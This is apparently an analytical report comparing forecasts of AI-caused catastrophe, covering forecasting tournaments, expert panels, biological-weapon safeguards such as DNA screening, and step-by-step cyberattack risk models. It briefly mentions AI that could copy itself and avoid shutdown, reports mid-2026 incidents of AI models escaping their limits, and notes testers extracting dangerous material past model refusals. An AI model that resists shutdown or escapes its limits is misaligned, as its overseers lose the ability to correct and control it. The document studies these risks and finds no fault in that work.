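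The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters. Their estimates of the chance of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI with broadly human-level or economically transformative abilities would arrive by 2070, so part of their disagreement with the experts was about how powerful AI would become.

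All of these forecasts date from before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed.

### Why eight weeks of debate changed little

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided specialists are in general.

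Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

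Lack of effort probably does not explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried expert spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two sides did not disagree mainly about the next few years. They searched for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

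That figure is an average over the possible answers, so it can be small even if one answer would change the forecast a lot. Suppose a sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 2% if METR found such abilities, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will. The sceptic's expected increase is 5% of 1.9 percentage points, or about 0.1 points.

The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. The mid-2026 incidents in which AI models escaped their limits are closer to that kind of evidence than anything available in 2023.

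The main disagreement was about speed. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the worried experts' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

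These dates reflect different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. A few more years of data on AI can't easily show which starting point is better.

### A panel that answers every month

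The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which the panel's medians show.

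Answers to precise questions can still be misinterpreted. In the first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But a forecaster who was sure 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if they were certain another option would be more popular. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report.

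The panel's ninth survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, covered the risks of AI. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, while the public's estimate was 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

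The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that experts and superforecasters both put the chance of a harm event by 2031 at one in four. This is almost certainly the chance that an event happens by 2031 if one ever happens, rather than the overall chance, because the sentence before it gives a date "conditional on a major AI-driven harm event occurring".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey. Experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work) existed. Assuming that panellists do agree by then, experts gave a 25% chance that the agreement would come by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would come by 2065.

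To get the overall chance of a harm event by 2031, we multiply the two numbers:

Experts: 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%

Superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%

By 2035, the chances are about 31% and 35%. These figures are approximate because a forecaster who gave a typical probability may not have given a typical date.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

Panellists also estimated, for two scenarios, the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

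| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without mentioning either scenario.

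Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. That is a reason to think slowing AI down would reduce the risk, but the forecasts don't show by how much, because a world with slow progress might also differ in other ways. Rapid progress would also bring benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress than with slow progress.

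Forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

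They also disagreed about how much of the danger to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a disaster of any kind would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some forecasters thought AI would soon play a part in almost any catastrophe, while others thought the risk of catastrophes not involving AI was large and separate.

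### Authoritarian governments and cybercrime

China and Russia are the only two of the world's ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes as authoritarian. The median expert and superforecaster expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Four would mean that at least two of the eight democracies in today's top ten had become authoritarian.

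Even that might not count as catastrophic on the Delphi scale, which rates an authoritarian takeover as "severe" and reserves the top level for global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule. The Delphi panel's 18% for power centralisation by 2030 looks high by comparison, since the forecasters gave a milder outcome a 25% chance by 2040, and only if AI progress was rapid. Delphi members may have been thinking of other harms, such as mass surveillance or financial losses.

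The forecasters predicted the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure.

| Median expert forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. Many forecasters expected deepfakes and personalised messages to make fraud more common.

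If we fill in the missing years along a straight line, rapid progress adds about $70 billion to reported losses between 2026 and 2030. Including losses in other countries and losses Americans never report would probably bring the total above $100 billion. A Delphi member who added up five years of losses could therefore expect AI-related cybercrime to be "catastrophic" without expecting any single large attack.

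### Jobs and wealth

The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with mitigations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025, when the Delphi study was under way, to February 2026.

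Economists gave an average 14% chance to a scenario in which AI in 2030 can outperform all software engineers and run companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. If that happened, the median economist expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 and to 55% by 2050. About half of the fall by 2050, or 10 million jobs, would be due to AI.

In this scenario, they expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. Without assuming rapid progress, they expected the share to rise only from 71.2% to 75% by 2050, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

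The rapid scenario could count as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale. A fall of 3.5 percentage points by 2030 amounts to nearly 10 million people. If AI caused half of that fall, and the people affected by AI would otherwise have earned $50,000 a year each, they would lose about $240 billion a year in pay. Yet economists expected the economy to grow unusually fast in this scenario, by 3.5% a year up to 2050, and few people would call that economic collapse.

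The economists gave the scenario a 14% chance, which is close to the Delphi panel's estimate for this risk. That may be a coincidence, but it shows that someone could make an ordinary economic forecast and still give a double-digit chance of "catastrophe".

Economists also estimated the effects of policies. They expected a job retraining programme to return about 2.8 million people to the workforce by 2030 if AI progress was rapid, reversing just over a quarter of the fall in the workforce. Although 72% supported the policy, they put the chance of the government adopting it at only 10%. The Delphi panel gave no such estimate for its mitigations.

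### Why the Delphi figures are higher

The Delphi panel's 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times the forecasting panel's 0.3%. The table shows roughly how much each difference between the two studies could contribute to the gap.

| Difference | Possible contribution |
|---|---|
| Severity threshold | Up to about 50 times |
| Time horizon | About 1.1 times |
| Who answered | Unknown |
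| Mean or median | About 2 to 3 times |
| Assumptions about safeguards | Up to about 1.8 times |

**Severity threshold.** The Delphi scale counts a million deaths as catastrophic, and financial losses alone can also qualify. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times as many deaths. The choice of threshold appears to make a large difference to the estimates. The forecasting panel's experts gave a probability of about 15.5% to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, about 50 times the 0.3% they gave to the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

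That comparison also shows that the threshold can't fully explain the difference. Any single AI disaster that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion would count as one of the forecasting panel's harm events, so its experts should put the probability of such a disaster at no more than 15.5%. The Delphi panel, however, put the probability of catastrophe from just one category of risk at 21.5%.

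Estimates for deaths alone are lower. Forecasters from the group Samotsvety (2024) gave a combined 10% chance that, within the next ten years, AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in a single year. If the risk is constant, that is about 5% over five years, a quarter of the Delphi panel's figure. The Delphi panel may therefore have been thinking largely of financial losses, or of harms such as the collapse of democracy.

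**Time horizon.** Both estimates run to 2030. The Delphi panel looked five years ahead and the forecasting panel about four and a half. This difference matters little, but the horizon matters much more in comparisons between the Delphi figures and forecasts for 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate for 2100 was 34 times their estimate for 2030.

The Delphi study's use of specialists does not seem to explain the gap, because the 0.3% also comes from experts, and the tournament's experts gave a similar 0.35% for 2030. Experts in the tournament did give far higher estimates than superforecasters, but on the smaller harm event, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts. The panel's superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability sooner, with a median date of 2028, two years before the experts'.

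The kind of expert could still affect the estimates. Delphi members rated only risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may be especially concerned about those risks. Nobody put the same question to both panels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The Delphi figures are means and the forecasting panel's are medians. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, the mean was 1.8 times the median for an "extremely bad" outcome and 3.2 times the median for extinction or similar disempowerment. If the same ratios held for the Delphi panel, its median for dangerous capabilities would be between 7% and 12%, below the forecasting panel's 15.5%.

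Samotsvety's published answers show the effect. Six forecasters gave AI probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The mean is 17% and the median 13%. Samotsvety got 9.7% by using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the highest answers than the ordinary mean does. This involves converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the six odds together, taking the sixth root and converting the result back to a probability.

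One forecaster's comment also shows how definitions affect the answers. This person gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it did not:

(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 40%

The 70% included wars fought with AI. Someone who counted those deaths as deaths from war would have given a lower figure.

The Delphi panel assumed that nobody would add new safeguards when it estimated 21.5%. The forecasting panel appears to have allowed for whatever governments and companies actually do in its estimate of 0.3%. When Delphi members assumed pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell by a factor of 1.8, to 12%.

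These effects overlap, so multiplying them all would exaggerate their combined size. But a fiftyfold effect from the threshold and a twofold effect from using means would together produce the whole gap, even if the two groups of experts were equally worried.

A better test would be to ask the same people about several thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) introduces a dashboard of weekly forecasts by AI models, which it says do not tire of such repetition as human forecasters do. Asking the models about several thresholds could show how their answers change, but not what the Delphi experts had in mind.

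### Agreement "within an order of magnitude"

Saeri and colleagues say their panel's judgements are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude" (a factor of ten). They cite one question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, from Metaculus, a site where anyone can post forecasts. The question covers events that cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. In December 2024, the combined probability estimate of 37 forecasters was 25%.

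This is close to the Delphi panel's 21%, but the questions are very different. The Metaculus question's threshold is 1,000 times lower for deaths and twice as high for financial losses. The question also covers about seven years, and a 25% risk over seven years is equivalent to about 19% over five. According to the forum post *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, the AI system must behave unexpectedly, so an attack in which AI follows a person's orders would not count, which rules out most of the Delphi panel's weapons and cyberattacks category.

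The estimate also depends heavily on the threshold here. The Metaculus estimate was 80% for AI malfunctions that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A question on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money, is a much closer match. It covers disasters "directly attributable to AI" that cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, and includes misuse. The forum post reports an estimate of 32%, higher than the Delphi panel's figure for any single risk.

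Small betting markets can be unreliable, however. On a related set of Manifold questions, each with fewer than 15 traders, the market gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. These estimates are inconsistent, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

The claim of agreement is therefore true for these two questions, but the standard is very loose. Any estimate above 2.5% is within a factor of ten of the Metaculus figure, and the Delphi panel's estimates for all 24 risks are above 2.5% even with mitigations. The panel would still have met the standard if it had given dangerous capabilities 3% instead of 21.5%.

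## Biological weapons: how named safeguards changed the forecasts

Each member of the Delphi panel had to imagine their own mitigations. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of biological risk by telling forecasters which safeguards to assume. The forecasters considered a world in which AI had made viruses much easier to create. The median expert thought that protections on AI models and compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders would together remove about two-thirds of the risk of a deadly epidemic in that world.

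### The forecasts for 2028

The researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (the prevention of deliberate or accidental outbreaks) and 22 superforecasters. The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to Time. Twenty-seven of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Some came from leading molecular biology laboratories. Others came from biosecurity think tanks or had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already worry about the subject.

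Participants first estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained particular abilities by early 2026. They also considered scenarios in which AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, with and without safeguards.

| What experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 | Equivalent over five years |
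|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the baseline) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 6.1% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The last column assumes the same risk every year. The superforecasters gave similar answers about AI's abilities.

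The second and third forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median expert gave a slightly higher risk for an AI system that answers questions about failed experiments than for one that lets half of all novices make a living virus, though the latter is more alarming. Perhaps some experts thought that an AI system able to match top virologists would also help skilled attackers. With only 46 experts, the difference may also be due to chance.

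### What the safeguards removed

For the first safeguard, experts assumed that the most advanced AI models had to be closed, meaning that developers keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to themselves. They also assumed measures against jailbreaking, which is getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The second safeguard was a legal requirement in the major economies for companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous material.

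With both in place, the forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. As a share of the whole risk, the fall is:

(1.25 − 0.4) / 1.25 = 68%

AI had raised the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, and as a share of that increase the fall is:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 89%

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from the second result that the safeguards brought the risk "back close to baseline". This probably overstates their effect, because the 0.3% baseline already includes the risk from whatever AI the experts expected by 2028. Suppose an expert saw a 10% chance that AI would reach the ability in question. For the overall forecast to be 0.3%, the risk without that ability must be about 0.19%. Measured from 0.19% instead of 0.3%, AI adds more risk, and the safeguards remove about 80% of what it adds.

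Screening also stops people who never use AI. If screening would have cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.2% in a world where AI gave no help, then a risk of 0.4% with both AI and screening means AI still doubles the risk.

The 0.4% forecast assumes both safeguards are in place. If the two were equally effective and worked independently, each would remove about 43% of the risk, and either one alone would leave a risk of about 0.7%, more than twice the baseline.

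### How widely forecasters disagree

In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a nearly identical question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The threshold differed only in that $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more.

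Those forecasts covered accidental releases as well as attacks. Protections on chatbots would do little to prevent a laboratory accident, so the 0.3% may include some risk that they cannot reduce.

The survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI's effect on biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 5.2% of them completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, although the organisers had removed the biological safeguards from some models.

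Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together.

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test, years before most experts in the 2025 study expected it. Taken literally, their forecasts imply that the annual risk is now 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median was still 0.3%. The two groups may have contained different people, but the second group evidently did not think o3's result had multiplied the risk by five.

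Evidence of practical skill would change the forecasts more. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the forecasters' median forecast would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% the 2025 experts gave for a similar ability. The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

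### Comparison with the Delphi panel

The Delphi panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by about 43% with mitigations, well below the 68% fall in the other study, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Williams and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | A catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks, which could be purely financial |
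| Period | One year, 2028 | Five years, to 2030 |
| World before safeguards | AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | Existing practices continue |
| Safeguards | Named, and mostly compulsory | Unnamed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" |
| Average | Median | Mean |
| Forecast | 1.25% falls to 0.4% | 21.0% falls to 12% |

The 43% should be compared with the 68%, since both are shares of the whole risk. The 89% has no counterpart in the Delphi study because nobody in that study estimated the risk without AI.

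The biological study's starting point makes a large reduction in forecast risk easier. Its experts imagined a world where AI had already created an unusual danger, then added safeguards designed to counter it. They also didn't have to allow for weak laws or half-hearted companies, because the question specified strong laws and committed companies.

The Delphi category also includes cyberattacks, which DNA screening cannot prevent, so the two results could be consistent. For example, if biological attacks made up 10 of the panel's 21 percentage points, and mitigations cut that part by 68% and the other 11 points by only 20%, the total would fall to 12%, the panel's figure. Nobody asked the panel for that split, so the example shows only that the experts don't necessarily disagree.

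In percentage points, however, the Delphi estimate fell more. Over five years, the named safeguards would lower the biological forecast by about 4 points, compared with a drop of 9 in the Delphi estimate.

### Building the risk up from its parts

The experts in the 2025 study gave a single number for a long chain of events that sceptics think needs closer attention. Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that researchers need both a sound account of how the harm would come about and a reliable way to test it before they can say whether AI raises biological risk.

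Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts such an account for one kind of attacker, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. His model has six parts:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus
- how often the authorities or practical obstacles would stop them
- what share would try in a given year
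- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people would then die

He estimated these from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

Righetti then asked what would change if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and could also produce satisfactory attack plans. Without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

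The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because, in the model, the newly capable people are less likely to try than specialists with doctorates. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and there are very few past attacks from which to estimate it.

Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about 20%. An annual risk of 1.0% therefore implies roughly one serious attack every 20 years, while the lower risk implies roughly one every 130 years.

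Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with overlapping 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, averaged over many possible years, in nearly all of which no such epidemic happens. The Delphi panel's threshold for catastrophe is also $100 billion, but it refers to a loss that actually occurs.

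Righetti's model and the 2025 study both suggest that AI could raise the annual risk several-fold, from well below 1% to around 1%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Righetti co-wrote the 2025 study and the Forecasting Research Institute helped him run the survey of reviewers. He also counts only lone attackers, while the institute's question covered every human cause, so similar totals would not show agreement about any one danger.

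The model's advantage is that a critic can change one part and see the effect. For example, Righetti's higher figure of 14,000 expected deaths a year would fall to about 4,500 if the 2025 study's safeguards cut it by the same 68%. Someone who doubted that the safeguards would work so well against a lone attacker could use a smaller cut.

### Models that anyone can download

The forecast of 0.4% depends on closed models, but capable open ones were already available when the study appeared in July 2025. That month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored 76.9% on questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 79.0% for human experts.

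According to 2025 slides on the California State Assembly's website, developers had repeatedly corrected closed models after testers got them to disclose dangerous material, but they cannot correct downloaded copies of open models. According to the slides, open models were less capable than closed ones "for the moment".

A ban on open releases would restrict only future models. The study's assumption can therefore still hold for abilities that no open model has yet, but it has already failed for those that open models do have. It also depends on almost complete international agreement, because an attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model, from any country.

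### Compulsory screening of DNA orders

Screening is now closer to what the experts assumed. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone receiving federal life-science research funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years.

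NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers vouched for themselves under the previous framework, whereas under the new policy the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

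But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The 2025 experts had assumed that the law would require suppliers themselves to screen, whoever the customer was.

Congress could create that duty. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every company selling to American customers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills were still pending in both chambers when NTI wrote in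 November.

The forecast also assumed laws in other major economies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. This would work better if the rules covered the whole market by law, rather than only federally funded buyers.

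IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers, not all of them, must screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided outsiders can't tell which ones do. An attacker would then risk exposure with every order. This deterrent doesn't work for open models, because people can use a downloaded model without anyone else knowing.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

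Adopting a safeguard does not ensure that it works. Zhang and Knight (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for computer-based biology tasks, and those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*, a summary of the same research, adds that the models' refusals seemed to make little difference.

That result is consistent with the Active Site trial, because it came from tasks on a computer and the trial tested laboratory work. But it weakens the case for assuming that protections on models will hold, since a forecast that relies on refusals is optimistic if they rarely stop novices in an experiment.

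Screening has weaknesses too. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that recent technical advances mean that current screening is insufficient by itself and that many existing systems need improvement. They write for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening and helped produce the IFP plan. They remain optimistic about better methods, but accept that screening may one day prove less robust than they had hoped.

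Their goals for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, just meeting both goals would mean about 72% of all suppliers could recognise such an order.

We can adjust the 2025 forecast for these doubts. An expert who gave the two safeguards an even chance of working as described, and otherwise expected no benefit, would calculate:

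(0.5 × 0.4%) + (0.5 × 1.25%) = 0.83%

The reduction is then 34%, half of the original 68%, and the remaining risk is nearly three times the baseline.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, reports the views of biologists who welcomed the American policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money it needs. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder and hoped that it would lead suppliers to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers only new DNA-making machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use.

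Gronvall also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate. Experts whose views are summarised in FAS (2026) likewise favoured several layers of defence, including controls on AI models and DNA orders, monitoring, and preparations that limit the damage when prevention fails. In Righetti's model, cutting the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 10% would halve the annual risk, even if every AI model were open and no supplier screened its orders.

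## Cyberattacks: estimates built up step by step

Righetti estimated the risk of bioterrorism by multiplying six factors. The research organisation SaferAI has used a similar method, called quantitative risk modelling, for nine kinds of cyberattack. Researchers split a harm into steps, ask experts about each step and combine the answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

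The idea comes from nuclear safety. American regulators published the first such study of reactors in 1975, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. After critics attacked the study's numbers, the regulators partly rejected those numbers in 1979. But the study had found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor faults, and faults of that kind led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year. A model can therefore help identify where risk comes from even if its estimate of the total is wrong.

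### The nine attacks

The researchers started with 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks that AI was unlikely to help with, and settled on nine after consulting four cybersecurity experts.

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small and medium-sized businesses |
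| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Organisations with sensitive data |
| One to three criminals | Stealing login details to sell | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| Organised criminal group | Overloading online services | Banks, shops and telecoms companies |
| Organised criminal group | Ransomware | Small companies |
| Organised criminal group | Ransomware | Large companies |
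| Highly capable state-level group | Sabotage | Small infrastructure operators |
| Highly capable state-level group | Sabotage | Large infrastructure operators |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage | Defence contractors |

For each attack, they calculated:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each part for a world in which attackers gain nothing from AI, using case studies, government data and security companies' reports, mostly from before 2024. These data are poor, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often hide attacks. An expert reviewed each model. As a test, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

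The chance of success is the most detailed part. The researchers took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as entering a network or stealing data. They kept only the stages an attack needs and multiplied the chances of passing each one. An attacker with an 80% chance of passing each of five stages would have a 33% chance of passing them all (0.8^5).

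### Adding AI to the models

The researchers then estimated how each part would change if attackers had full use of an AI system with a given level of ability. They defined ability by two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, experts had to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve it and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones.

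The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method. Each expert studied the question and answered alone. The group then discussed the answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters. Afterwards, each expert answered again, and the researchers combined these second answers. Unlike the Delphi panel's members, these experts could clear up a misread question by talking to each other, but they had less anonymity.

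For each question, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and the highest. The researchers combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part of the model from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the total is.

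One model required 50 estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the researchers used human estimates only for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions in the roles of five invented security specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### Which attacks gained most from AI

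With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI could already research victims and write convincing personal emails. But neither benchmark tests those skills, so this result depends on them extrapolating from tests of other skills.

Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall, however, is probably a side effect of how the simulated experts described their uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a formula in which the average depends on the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

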